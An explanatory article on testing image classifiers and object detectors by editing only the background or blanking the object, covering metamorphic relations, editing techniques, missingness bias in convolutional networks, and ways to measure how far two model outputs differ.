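# How reliable are image classifiers and detectors when irrelevant parts of the image change?

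## What does it mean to test a model by changing what should not matter?

Image classifiers and object detectors are programs that identify what a photograph shows. A classifier labels the whole picture, for example as "car", while a detector also marks where each object is. Nearly all current ones are neural networks, which engineers train on large collections of labelled photographs instead of writing rules by hand. Such a network can learn to recognise cars by their wheels and windows, but it can also learn that cars usually stand on roads. As Li (2026) notes in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, the network may therefore no longer recognise a car that is cut out of its street scene and pasted onto a picture of clouds.

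Researchers test for this behaviour by taking a photograph (the source image), editing only the background to make a second picture (the follow-up image), and comparing the model's outputs on the two. The background is everything outside the target object, including other objects. If the target is a computer mouse on a desk, the keyboard beside it is background. Much of the vocabulary comes from two papers by Tian, Ma and colleagues: *Testing Deep Learning Models for Image Analysis Using Object-Relevant Metamorphic Relations* (2019) and its reworked version, *To What Extent Do DNN-based Image Classification Models Make Unreliable Inferences?* (2021). Both papers use "inference" for a model's output on one image.

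### What the models output

A classifier chooses from a fixed set of labels. ImageNet, the dataset behind most of this research, has 1,000 labels, and its 2012 validation set has 50,000 images split evenly among them. For each image, the classifier gives every label a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. Its answer is the label with the highest probability. A toy classifier with four labels might give 0.62 to "mouse", 0.25 to "keyboard", 0.08 to "cup" and 0.05 to "lamp". Its answer is "mouse", and its certainty is the gap between the two highest probabilities, here 0.37.

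Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the correct label comes first in the list, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which it is among the first five. In the 2019 study, a large network, ResNet-152, had a top-1 accuracy of 80.6% and a top-5 accuracy of 95.3%, while the much smaller SqueezeNet had 56.1% and 79.1%. The 40 ImageNet classifiers that Li compared in 2026 had accuracies from 63.1% to 88.9%.

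All this assumes one label per picture (single-label classification). Many photographs show several things, and in multi-label classification the model may return several labels. The probabilities no longer have to add up to 1, and the model returns every label with a probability at or above a cut-off, usually 0.5. Tian and colleagues use a photograph of a person, a motorcycle and an airplane from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 labels. A model that gives 0.8 to "person", 0.7 to "airplane", 0.2 to "motorcycle" and 0.6 to "car" returns "person, airplane, car". They count that as wrong because only an exact match with the full set of labels is correct. A single probability that drops from 0.51 to 0.49 can therefore change whether the whole image counts as correct.

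A detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence, and users discard boxes below a confidence threshold they choose. A box usually counts as being in the right place if its intersection over union (IoU) with an annotated box reaches a set threshold. IoU is the area where the two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. For example, if an annotator drew a box 100 pixels square around a dog and the detector returns a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right, the overlap is 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels, the total area is 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000 pixels, and the IoU is 0.67. This detection is correct at an IoU threshold of 0.5 but a mistake at 0.75.

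The standard summary score, average precision, builds on that rule. Padilla, Netto and da Silva, in *A Survey on Performance Metrics for Object-Detection Algorithms*, describe the calculation. One sorts the boxes for a label by confidence and works down the list. At each step one computes the precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and the recall (the share of annotated objects found so far). Say the test images contain three dogs and the detector returns four boxes, the third of which is the off-centre one above. With an IoU threshold of 0.5:

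| Confidence | IoU with a dog | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.92 | yes | 1 | 1/3 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | no | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 0.7 | 0.67 | yes | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 0.4 | 0 | no | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Each level of recall then gets the highest precision that the detector reaches at that level or above. Here the first third of the recall scale gets 1, the second third gets 2/3, and the last third gets 0 because the detector never finds the third dog. The average precision is 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2/3, or about 0.56. If we raise the IoU threshold to 0.75, the off-centre box becomes an error and the score falls to 0.33, although the detector's output has not changed. Padilla and colleagues therefore insist that anyone who reports an average precision must state the threshold. The COCO benchmark averages the score over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. The averaging rule also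 matters a little. In Padilla and colleagues' example, with 24 boxes and 15 objects, one common rule gives 26.84% and another gives 24.56%. The mean of the average precision over all labels is called mAP.

### Why a high test score leaves the question open

Accuracy counts correct answers regardless of how the model reached them. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) point out that a model can improve its score by using any correlation between pictures and labels that also holds in the test set. Backgrounds provide many such correlations. The researchers trained networks on pictures with the object removed, using nine broad classes such as dog, bird and vehicle. The networks still classified roughly 40–50% of test images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing.

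Those networks had only backgrounds to learn from, so the result shows that backgrounds contain information about the label, but not whether an ordinary model uses it. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested models trained on ordinary photographs by erasing the object from 1,137 ImageNet pictures and filling the hole by inpainting, in which software invents plausible surroundings. Six representative models still put the missing object's label first 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 labels. About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 labels most similar to the right one. When the object was instead shown alone on a plain or noisy backdrop, accuracy fell by 12–16 percentage points. So the models rely mainly on the object, but some of the correct answers in an ordinary accuracy figure depend on its surroundings,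 and the figure doesn't show which ones.

Models with equal scores can also behave differently. The same training procedure on the same data can produce many distinct models that do equally well on test data of the usual kind, which *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls *underspecification*. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, give an example from vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. They ranked 18 of these models by their errors on yes/no questions about random objects, then by how often each one reported an object that the scene suggested but did not contain, such as a remote control. The rank correlation between the two lists was −0.15, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation, so a model's place on the first list was almost no guide to its place on the second.

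Measuring accuracy only on difficult images, such as those that lack the usual cue, can be a fairly good way to detect a model's dependence on that cue. Mohammad and Younis (2026) deliberately planted misleading cues in *HullProbe*, a study of ship classifiers. Accuracy on the worst-affected group of images fell as the classifier's dependence on the cue increased, with a correlation of −0.94 across 45 configurations. But this method needs labels that mark which images lack the cue, and in natural photographs the cue may be unknown. Editing an image and checking whether the output changes tests the dependence directly.

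### Testing without an answer key

In software testing, a test oracle is whatever supplies the correct output for a test. For an ordinary test photograph, the oracle is the label that a human annotator gave it, but nobody has specified the correct output for an edited version. If the edit turns the desk grey, the label "mouse" presumably still applies, but it is unclear what probability it should have. If the edit removes the mouse, there may be no right label, yet a single-label classifier's probabilities still add up to 1, so some label has to come first. *DILLEMA* (2025), a method that generates test images for classifiers and driving systems, starts from the same problem.

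Metamorphic testing, which dates from 1998, checks how two outputs relate to each other, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct output for either input. Tian and colleagues explain it with a program that computes the sine function. A tester may not know the sine of 0.5, but does know that sin(π + x) must equal −sin(x) for every x. So the tester runs the program on 0.5 and then on π + 0.5. If the first output is 0.479, the second must be −0.479, and any difference beyond rounding means the program has a fault. Here 0.5 is the source input, π + 0.5 is the follow-up input, and the equation is the metamorphic relation. A pair of outputs that breaks the relation is called a violation.

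Passing the test proves much less than failing it. A program that returned zero for every number would satisfy the sine relation. Likewise, a classifier that labeled every picture "mouse" would give the same answer whatever the background. One relation is therefore not enough for images, and Tian's group uses two.

The object-preserving relation covers edits that leave the target object alone and alter the rest: the model should give the same answer as before. The object-corrupting relation covers edits that remove or paint over the object and leave the rest. Here the answer should change, or at least become less certain. To write this down, let M(i) be the model's output for the source image i, and let D be a distance, a number that expresses how far apart two outputs are. With i′p for the follow-up image that keeps the object and i′c for the one that corrupts it, the relations are:

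- object-preserving: D(M(i), M(i′p)) ≤ Δp
- object-corrupting: D(M(i), M(i′c)) ≥ Δc

The tester chooses the thresholds Δp and Δc. The first relation sets a maximum for how much the output may change, and the second sets a minimum.

If the model labels the photograph of the computer mouse "mouse", the tester can check both relations by painting over parts of the image. The tester first paints over everything except the mouse. If the label changes to "cup", the model has violated the object-preserving relation, because the mouse is still there and the change in the background altered the label. The tester then returns to the original photograph and paints over only the mouse. If the model still outputs "mouse", with higher certainty than before, it has violated the object-corrupting relation, because no mouse remains to justify the label. In the 2021 version, a drop in certainty is enough to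 satisfy this second relation, even if the label stays the same.

The two papers number the relations in opposite order, so the object-preserving relation is MR-1 in the 2019 paper and MR-2 in the 2021 paper. Its wording also changed, from a "similar" result in 2019 to the same label in 2021.

Tian and colleagues call an inference that violates either relation an "unreliable inference", and they take it to rest mainly on features outside the object. They apply the test mostly to images that the model classified correctly, because a wrong answer might concern something that is not in the picture. Calling the inference unreliable goes a step beyond the observation, because a violation of the object-preserving relation shows that the background made a difference but does not rule out that the object did too. The sine identity is a theorem, so a violation is a fault by definition, whereas the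 rule about backgrounds in the mouse example is a judgment about what ought to matter.

Both relations also treat the object as a single block, so they can't show which parts of it a classifier uses. In *HullProbe*, the hull accounted for about 46% of the measured sensitivity of a classifier of 26 ship types, even though hulls look much the same from type to type. The classifier did follow the more distinctive superstructure when the two conflicted. But a ship classifier that used only the hull could pass both tests, because the hull is kept or removed with the rest of the ship.

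### Tests that resemble this one

Tian's group calls its edits "mutations", which can be confused with mutation testing, an older technique that alters the program under test. *DeepMutation* (2018) adapted that technique to neural networks. The tester makes small changes to the training data or the training program, trains a new network from the result, and runs both the original and the altered network on the test set. A better test set reveals more differences between the two networks. The method therefore evaluates the test data, while editing a photograph's background evaluates the model.

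A faster variety alters the finished network's weights or structure instead of retraining it. *TensorMutation* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2026) cites a comparison on one small network that reads handwritten digits, in which altering the finished network took under 49 minutes and retraining took more than 123 hours. Earlier work by the same researchers had found that the retrained versions resemble real programming faults more closely, and *TensorMutation* attempts to predict the effect of retraining without doing it. Neither method edits the test pictures, but researchers have also used altered networks to check how good metamorphic tests are.

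Other metamorphic tests edit the whole picture. In *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems*, De Silva, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) applied simulated weather, noise, blur and many other changes to the query images of systems that search for similar pictures. The system should return pictures of the same category before and after. Such tests are useful for a surveillance camera in the rain, but rain affects both the object and the background, so a failure does not show which change caused it. The group also warns that if an edit destroys the category of the picture, the model is not to blame for the failure. The same warning applies to background edits.

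NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes adversarial examples as inputs that an attacker alters, often minimally, so that the model's classification changes while people still recognise the original class. The attacker searches for a change that will fool the model, in some cases with full access to its internals, and may alter any pixel, including those of the object. A background test, by contrast, normally uses a visible edit that is confined to one region and chosen without regard to the model's weaknesses. But a background test can also search for changes that fool the model. Xiao and colleagues searched for the worst background for each object instead of picking one at random, and found that 87.5% of the objects had at least one background that made the model output the background's class.

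## How is an image edited, and what does the edit itself do to the model?

To edit only the background, the tester has to know which pixels belong to the object. Human annotators mark the object with either a bounding box, which is a rectangle around it, or a mask, which follows its outline pixel by pixel. In 2021, Tian and colleagues used the boxes that come with ImageNet and the masks that come with COCO. For datasets that have neither, they suggest finding the objects with a detector, although the detector's mistakes would then become part of the test.

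Testers accept boxes because most of the area inside a box belongs to the object, but this is only just true. Bersch and colleagues used masks to cut 12,321 objects out of ImageNet pictures, and in their test images the object filled a little over half of its box on average. If the tester keeps such a box and blanks out everything else, almost half of what remains is still background, such as the grass between a dog's legs. Masks have a different weakness when the tester removes the object. Painting an airplane black along its exact outline leaves a black airplane shape, which a classifier may recognise. Painting the whole box hides the shape but also removes some of the background.

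Many photographs contain several objects. In the 2021 study, the target in a single-label test is every object with the annotated label, and in a multi-label test it is all the annotated objects. With the photograph of a person, a motorcycle and an airplane, the tester therefore keeps or removes all three together. This test would not reveal whether a model inferred the motorcycle from its rider, because the rider never counts as background.

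### The edits one by one

In 2019, Tian and colleagues used 38 editing operations, including most of the common techniques. Twenty-five keep the object and change the rest of the image, and the other 13 remove the object and keep the rest.

| Purpose | What the software does | Number of versions |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the object | Pastes it onto a new background and smooths the edge | 12 (one per background) |
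| Keep the object | Blends it into a new background | 12 (one per background) |
| Keep the object | Turns everything else grey and smooths the edge | 1 |
| Remove the object | Paints it in one colour and smooths the edge | 9 (one per colour) |
| Remove the object | Fills the hole with an inpainting tool | 2 (one per tool) |
| Remove the object | Fills it with the average colour of the pixels just around it | 2 (mean and median) |

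The simplest of these edits is the plain fill. An image stores each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, and the software sets every pixel in the region to the same three numbers. Black is 0, 0, 0 and white is 255, 255, 255. For the last row of the table, the software computes the colour from the pixels between the object's mask and its box, so that the patch resembles its surroundings. This works only for images annotated with both a mask and a box.

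For the composites, the researchers used the top 12 different pictures from an online search for "background", so the new scenes had no particular connection with the objects. They softened the hard edge left by pasting in each object with a median filter, which replaces each pixel along the boundary with the median of the pixels around it. For example, if the values in a small neighbourhood are 40, 42, 45, 200 and 210, the central pixel becomes 45.

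A mask with soft edges has a similar effect. In the composites that Li made for the 2026 pairing study, each pixel has a mask level *a* between 0 (all background) and 255 (all object). If *u* is the brightness of the object at that point and *v* the brightness of the new background, the pixel in the composite gets

(*a* × *u* + (255 − *a*) × *v*) / 255,

rounded to a whole number. On the edge, where *a* might be 128, an object value of 200 and a background value of 100 give 150.

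The blending operation in the second row of the table hides the seam best, making it almost invisible. It uses seamlessClone, a function from the OpenCV software library, which preserves the differences between neighbouring pixels inside the object but recalculates the colours to match the new background at the boundary. Recalculating the colours can alter the object that the edit is supposed to preserve. For example, a white dog pasted into a dark scene may turn grey.

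Inpainting tools fill the hole left by a removed object. The two in the 2019 catalogue, also from OpenCV, extend the surrounding colours inward from the edge of the hole, which works well for scratches but tends to smear larger areas. Newer tools are neural networks trained on many photographs to fill the hole with what usually appears in such a place.

A generative model can also draw the new scene, a technique missing from the 2019 catalogue. Li mentions several such benchmarks, including Spawrious, a dataset of generated images with controlled combinations of object and location. A generated picture has no seam, but if the generator redraws the whole picture, it may change the object as well, so someone has to check that the original label still applies.

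### Why the 2021 study used only plain colours

For their second paper, Tian and colleagues dropped nearly all of this and kept only black, grey and white fills. Filling the background with each colour gives three follow-up images for the object-preserving relation, and filling the object gives three for the object-corrupting relation. They count a relation as violated only if at least two of its three follow-up images violate it.

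One reason they blank out the region completely is to avoid choosing a threshold for each edit. An edit can damage an object slightly or severely, and a slight edit should presumably change the output less. But there is no good measure of severity, so the tester would not know which threshold suits which edit. If every edit blanks out the whole region, the tester only has to check whether the label stayed the same. They were not trying to make realistic pictures, and they compare the result to the view from a partly blocked camera.

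One reason to replace a background with plain grey is to avoid adding anything new to the image. If a tester replaces a street with a beach and the label changes from "car" to something else, the cause may be the missing street or the added beach. With grey, the missing street seems to be the only explanation.

DeepFill, an inpainting neural network from 2018, was tested as an alternative, but it failed to remove all traces of a pitcher from one test photograph and took about 15 seconds per image. At that speed, editing each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images once would take over 200 hours. The leftover traces are the more serious problem, because if a classifier correctly outputs "pitcher" based on the part still visible, the test may count the answer as a violation.

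Better tools have not removed this problem. When Bersch and colleagues made backgrounds for their 2026 study, automatic inpainting often produced repeated textures or implausible structures, or left parts of the object visible. So a person selected the area to erase in each picture, repeated the inpainting if necessary and kept only the results that looked right. This manual work limits how many images a tester can prepare, whereas software can fill all 50,000 validation images with grey in a few minutes.

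The case for using plain colours depends on the colours themselves not influencing the model. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that a colour might, so they take a majority vote across three colours. The vote protects against an effect specific to one colour, but not against an effect that all three share.

### When the blank region changes the answer

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) reports such a common effect. In one example, ResNet-50, a convolutional network of the kind that dominated image classification in the 2010s, correctly classified a photograph of a flatworm. When the researchers blacked out small squares at random, the network's answer became "crossword puzzle". Blacking out the squares that mattered most to the network, or those that mattered least, also led to wrong answers, including "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling". A pattern of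 black squares looks a bit like a crossword, so the mask seems to have determined the answer, even though much of the worm was still visible.

*Missingness bias* is a systematic error caused by how a tester marks part of an image as missing. It arises because a convolutional network slides small filters over a complete grid of pixels and needs a value at every point. No value means "ignore this", so the network treats black pixels like those of any other colour.

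Vision transformers do not have this restriction. A transformer cuts the image into patches, usually 16 pixels square, and converts each one into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. The later layers exchange information between tokens and can work with any number of them. The tester can therefore delete the tokens for the unwanted region, and the network computes its answer from the rest. With the flatworm, a small transformer called ViT-S kept the correct label in two of the three cases and answered "sea slug" in the other.

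For the full experiment, the researchers took every fifth image from the ImageNet validation set, 10,000 images, and divided each into 196 squares. They removed the squares step by step in three orders: at random, most important first and least important first. They ranked the squares with a saliency map, which estimates how strongly each pixel affects a network's output, and used the same ranking for both networks. They blacked out the squares for ResNet-50 and deleted the corresponding tokens for ViT-S. The two networks are similar in size, with 26 and 22 million parameters.

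The researchers first looked at which labels the networks chose. The images are spread evenly over the 1,000 labels, so the answers should be too. When they blacked out half of each image at random, ResNet-50 chose a few labels far too often, among them "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". ViT-S's answers stayed roughly even.

ResNet-50 also changed its answer after losing only a few squares, even when the least important ones were removed first. This order serves as a control, since removing unimportant squares should do little harm at first if the network changes its answer because it has lost useful information. By the time a quarter of the image was black, ResNet-50's new answers were mostly unrelated to the original ones, as measured by distance in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. When ViT-S changed its answer, the new label was usually related to the old one,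 as a sea slug is to a flatworm.

Jain and colleagues got nearly the same results when they replaced black with the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel, so the colour black was not the cause. Blurring the squares reduced the bias but did not remove it, and blurred regions still contain information, so people could often guess what the picture showed. The researchers found the same pattern in several other convolutional networks and with irregular regions instead of squares.

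Deleting tokens explains only part of the transformer's advantage. When both networks had pixels blacked out, ViT-S still did much better than ResNet-50, though not as well as it did with deleted tokens. The network therefore matters as well as the edit, and a tester who uses the same grey fill for both kinds of network may be giving the convolutional one a harder test.

I expect this bias to be weaker when only the background is blanked out. A blanked background is usually one large connected area, while the main experiment scattered small squares over the whole image, object included, and the bias became weaker when the squares were very large. A second experiment is closer to a background test. The researchers took 21,634 COCO images that contain people, blanked out the people and compared the labels for everything else before and after. They measured agreement by Jaccard similarity, the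 number of labels that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. If a model first outputs "dog, frisbee, car" and then "dog, frisbee", the similarity is 2/3. ViT-S kept its other labels more consistently than ResNet-50. But a person is also useful context for recognizing a frisbee, so the difference may partly reflect how much each network relies on context.

Because of missingness bias, blanking is generally likely to exaggerate violations of the object-preserving relation and understate violations of the object-corrupting one. In the object-preserving test, the bias pushes the model towards a new label and creates violations unrelated to the original background. In the object-corrupting test, a new label is the desired result, so the same push can hide a violation. There are exceptions, since a black rectangle in place of a television may well look like a television.

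The bias can also distort the tools that researchers use to check such tests, such as LIME, which explains a classification by switching regions of the image off and on and recording how the output changes. LIME usually switches a region off by painting it a plain colour. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight different colours and found that the regions it marked as important for ResNet-50 agreed across colours hardly more than random choices would. In 2019, Tian and colleagues showed students LIME explanations of ResNet-152, a larger network of the same family, and had them judge whether low-scoring inferences were really problematic. If missingness bias affected both the scores and the explanations, the agreement between them is weaker evidence than it appears.

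One remedy is to train the network on partly blanked images so that such images are no longer unfamiliar to it. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half of the squares blacked out at random, and it then kept its original answer much more often. They also retrained ViT-S with half of its tokens deleted, but its behavior changed little. Retraining produces a different model, however, so a tester learns little from the retrained copy about whether the network already in use depends on backgrounds.

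### Does the problem persist in newer models?

The 2022 experiments used networks trained with only two basic alterations, random crops and mirror images. Many later training recipes also erase parts of the images or paste in pieces of others, and the retraining result suggests that networks trained this way should be less sensitive to blank regions. Results for the 2022 ResNet-50 may therefore overstate the problem for current models.

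There is little later direct evidence. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives more examples of the same contrast, in which transformers classify partly masked images correctly when the tester discards the masked tokens, while ResNet-50 puts the images into wrong but plausible categories. These are selected examples, and the convolutional network is again ResNet-50, so they don't show how common the error is or whether newer convolutional networks share it.

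*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) measured the bias in classifiers for medical images, text and tabular data. Recalibration, which adjusts a finished model's outputs without changing the model, often reduced the bias more than retraining or changing the architecture did. A model designed to handle missing inputs is evidently not guaranteed to avoid the bias. XGBoost, a method for tabular data with this ability, showed more bias on two medical datasets, though whether the same can happen with transformers and photographs is a separate question.

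The best recent evidence on objects against blank backgrounds comes from Bersch and colleagues, who tested 35 models on cut-out objects placed on three neutral fills. The fills were black, white and "1/f noise", a random pattern in which coarse variations are stronger than fine ones, roughly as in natural photographs. Accuracy was much the same on all three. Choosing black over white will therefore probably make little difference to average accuracy, though a model may still fail on different images depending on the fill.

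Similar results across fills rule out an effect specific to one colour, but they don't show that the fills are harmless, because blank regions of any colour could affect the model. Jain and colleagues also found little difference between fills, in networks that all the plain fills disrupted.

A better argument is the size of the total loss, which was the 12–16 points already mentioned for the six representative models of Bersch and colleagues, including ResNet-50. This loss combines the effect of the missing context with any harm from the blank area, so the blank area is unlikely to lower accuracy by more than that on average, unless removing distracting backgrounds made up for part of the harm. Li's results also suggest that the harm is limited, since none of 64 combinations of an object and a kind of scene raised the average accuracy of 20 classifiers by more than 1.3 points over the same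 objects on flat grey. A whole object on a plain field thus seems much easier to classify than a worm behind black squares.

### Separating the paste from the new scene

Composites avoid the blank region, but the object has a cut edge, it may have a new size and position, and its lighting may not match the scene. If accuracy falls, the tester needs to know how much of the fall is due to these side effects.

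Li tested whether the edit itself affects a classifier by pasting each object back onto its own surroundings. The result, which Li calls a check image, differs from the original photograph only in the blending at the object's edge and in one extra round of cropping and resizing. For each set of photographs, Li made 800 check images and counted how many of these, and how many of the 800 originals, each classifier got right. If the two counts differed by more than 8 (1% of 800), Li excluded the classifier from the main test on that set.

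Of the 20 classifiers that Li held out for the main test, 18 passed on the first set, 14 on the second and all 20 on the third. In six of the eight failures, the paste made the classifier more accurate, which shows that an edit does not always do harm. Only one classifier, Wide ResNet-50-2, failed twice, so the result seems to depend on the photographs as well as the classifier. Excluding the classifiers that failed made little difference to the main finding for the second set. Accuracy on the hardest combination of objects and scenes was 6.6 points lower than on random combinations for the 14 that passed, and 6.9 points lower for all 20.

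This check is weak because it measures only the net change in correct answers. PoolFormer-S24 passed on the first set with 7 more correct answers than before, but 15 right answers had become wrong and 22 wrong answers had become right. Another 16 had changed from one wrong label to another, so the paste altered 53 of the 800 answers, or 6.6%. For the other classifiers, it altered between 6 and 40 answers on that set. These figures might be higher in an ordinary ImageNet test, because Li combined the relevant ImageNet labels into eight broad ones, such as "dog" and "truck", so a change from one breed of dog to another does not count.

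A small net change may be acceptable in a study of average accuracy. But a metamorphic test compares the two answers for each image, so it would report 53 violations for PoolFormer-S24 even though the background was practically the same. A tester could address this by comparing each composite with the check image of the same object instead of the original photograph. Both images would then contain a pasted object and would differ mainly in the scene.

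Even so, this check can't rule out that pasting an object into a different scene does more damage than pasting it back into its own. In the original scene, the direction of the light and the colours already match. A mask around a dog might also include a thin strip of grass, which is invisible on the original lawn but forms a green halo on snow.

To test whether the edges of objects in foreign scenes caused the loss, Li altered the masks and repeated the comparison. Trimming one pixel from the edge of every object changed the average loss for the 14 classifiers from 6.6 to 6.8 points. Blurring the edges changed the average loss for all 20 classifiers from a slightly different baseline of 6.5 points to 6.2. Both changes are within the margin of error, so halos and sharp edges probably do not explain the loss.

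Bersch and colleagues pasted objects into increasingly unrelated scenes, and accuracy fell by an average of 14.5 points from the most related scenes to the least related. To test statistically whether the pasting could explain this, they recorded 18 properties of each composite, such as the object's size, its distance from the border and the complexity of its outline. All were nearly uncorrelated with how well the scene matched the object (at most 0.027). In a separate sample of 30,000 composites, they measured the jump in brightness and colour at the object's edge, and accounting for it barely changed the trend.

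The difficulty of the individual cut-outs mattered more. Some objects are hard to recognise on any background, and these were spread slightly unevenly over the scenes. Adjusting for this, and for placement, size and the difficulty of each background, reduced the fall from 14.5 to 9.9 points, so roughly a third of the raw trend was probably not due to the mismatch. Such adjustments work only for properties that have been measured or that stay the same for a given object or background. They do not correct for, say, a shadow that falls the wrong way in one composite.

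Same-class swaps don't require such a list of properties. In the ImageNet-9 tests of Xiao and colleagues, which Li describes briefly, an object is pasted onto a background from another picture of the same class or from a picture of a random class. Suppose a classifier is right for 90% of the original photographs, 84% of the same-class composites and 76% of the random ones. The 6-point drop from the originals to the same-class composites includes any accuracy lost to pasting. The further 8-point drop mainly reflects the class of the background, because both kinds of composite involve pasting and most of its effect cancels out when they are compared.

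The cancellation is imperfect because a dog moved from one lawn to another will usually fit in better than a dog moved onto the sea, so some of the 8 points may still come from a more visible seam. The second gap also combines two effects, since a lawn may help the classifier recognise the dog and the sea may mislead it. Separating them would require showing the same dog without a scene, which means going back to a plain fill that may introduce its own bias.

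## How is the difference between two answers measured?

After the edit, the tester has two outputs, and the *D* in the metamorphic relations needs a definition. Some definitions give only a yes or no, while others use every probability in the list, and they can disagree about which of two edits changed the answer more. The toy classifier that labelled the photograph of a computer mouse can show this. Suppose two background edits, A and B, lead to these probabilities:

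| | mouse | keyboard | cup | lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source image | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| After edit A | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| After edit B | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Edit A changes the answer to "keyboard". After edit B the answer is still "mouse", with more certainty than before.

### The top label

The coarsest distance depends only on the top-ranked label. In 2021, Tian and colleagues defined *D* for the object-preserving relation as 0 if the label stays the same and 1 if it changes. Their threshold is 0, so every change of label is a violation. Edit A gets 1 and edit B gets 0.

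This rule is easy to apply, but it leaves out how much the scores change. *D* is 0 if the score for "mouse" falls from 0.99 to 0.34 and the next-highest label reaches 0.33, but it is 1 if "mouse" falls from 0.51 to 0.49 and the only other label rises to 0.51.

A label flip depends on how narrowly the label won and on how far the edit moved the output. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, put this into a formula. It uses logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. Let γ be the gap between the two highest logits for the source image, and let ‖Δ‖ be the size of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the logits. The label can flip only if

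γ ≤ √2 × ‖Δ‖.

Suppose the gap is 1. The smallest change that closes it lowers the winning score by 0.5 and raises the rival score by 0.5, so ‖Δ‖ is √(0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.71, and √2‖Δ‖ equals the gap. An image with a gap of 0.1 needs only a tenth of this change, so if its answer flips, the narrow gap may be more responsible than the edit.

The result also depends on how specific the labels are, since a broad label such as Li's "dog" does not show a change of breed.

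### Adding certainty

For the object-corrupting relation, the 2021 definition also uses certainty, the gap between the label's probability *p*ₗ and that of its nearest rival:

C = min |*p*ₗ − *p*ⱼ|, over all other labels *j*.

*D* is 1 if the label changes, or if it stays the same and *C* falls. Otherwise *D* is 0, and the pair violates the relation. A classifier therefore passes the test even if its certainty only drops from 0.900 to 0.899 after someone paints over the mouse.

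Certainty can also rise while the label's own probability falls. Suppose an edit lowers the probability of "mouse" from 0.50 to 0.45 and that of "keyboard" from 0.40 to 0.20, with the rest spread over many labels. The certainty rises from 0.10 to 0.25, so the pair counts as a violation.

The gap between the top two labels can stay the same after a flip. If "mouse" and "keyboard" exchange probabilities of 0.62 and 0.25, the gap is 0.37 both times. The 2021 definition avoids this problem by checking the label first. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) instead always subtracts the highest score among the other labels from the *original* label's score, so the gap becomes negative after a flip. With probabilities, this signed gap goes from 0.37 to −0.03 after edit A and to 0.48 after edit B.

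Sahoo and colleagues computed the gap from logits, for models that classify a picture by comparing it with text descriptions. They pasted birds onto new backgrounds and measured the average change in the gap when the background switched between land and water. To control for the effect of pasting, as the same-class swaps described earlier do, they divided that average by the average change when the new background was the same type as the old one. The ratio was between 1.39 and 1.67 in their main tests.

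Kalita and Singh use two measures that average over several edits of the same image. Label stability is the share of edits that leave the label unchanged. Confidence deviation is the average absolute change in the highest probability, whichever label has it. They point out that confidence deviation can be close to 0 even when the label changes, so they report both.

Neither measure needs the correct label, so both can be used to look for wrong answers on unlabelled images. In Kalita and Singh's tests, a combination of the two detected errors on ordinary test images less well than the highest probability for the unedited image alone. Their edits were mild changes to the whole picture, such as slight rotation and blur, so the result may not carry over to edits that replace the background.

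### Comparing sets of labels

In multi-label classification, the strictest rule is again equality. Tian and colleagues set *D* to 0 only if the two sets of labels are identical. If a model first outputs "person, motorcycle, airplane" and then "person, airplane, car", *D* is 1, just as it would be if all three labels had changed.

Two common measures that give partial credit are the Jaccard similarity described earlier and Hamming loss. Hamming loss is the number of labels that appear in exactly one of the two sets, divided by the number of labels the model can choose from.

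In the example, two labels are in both sets and four are in at least one, so the Jaccard similarity is 0.5. Two of COCO's 80 labels, "motorcycle" and "car", are in exactly one set, so the Hamming loss is 2/80, or 0.025.

Now suppose another picture's only label changes from "dog" to "cat". The Hamming loss is again 0.025, but the Jaccard similarity is 0. The Hamming loss is low because the model correctly leaves out 78 labels both times, which is easy when most pictures contain only a few of the 80 things. Jaccard similarity is therefore usually more informative for background tests. It is undefined when both sets are empty, which can happen after the tester removes an object, so the tester has to choose a value, normally 1.

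All three measures apply after the model has discarded labels below its cut-off, so a fall from 0.99 to 0.51 makes no difference.

To catch smaller changes in the object-corrupting test, Tian and colleagues define each label's certainty as |2*p* − 1|, the gap between the probability that the label applies and the probability that it does not. If the set of labels stays the same, *every* label in it must lose certainty. Suppose the tester paints over all the objects, and the probability of "person" falls from 0.80 to 0.60 and that of "airplane" from 0.70 to 0.55, but that of "motorcycle" rises from 0.60 to 0.61. The pair is a violation, though only "motorcycle" gained certainty.

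### The object-relevancy score

In 2019, Tian and colleagues used a finer measure, which combines the probability of the correct label with its rank. Let *p* and *j* be its probability and rank for the source image, and *p*′ and *j*′ the same for the follow-up image. Each edit that keeps the object gets a preserving term, and each edit that removes it gets a removing term:

- preserving term = [1 − max(0, *p* − *p*′)/*p*] × [1 − max(0, 1/*j* − 1/*j*′)]
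- removing term = [max(0, *p* − *p*′)/*p*] × [max(0, 1/*j* − 1/*j*′)]

The left factor measures the loss of probability as a share of the original probability. The right factor measures the loss of rank and gives most weight to the top places. A fall from first to second changes 1/*j* by 0.5, while a fall from fourth to fifth changes it by 0.05.

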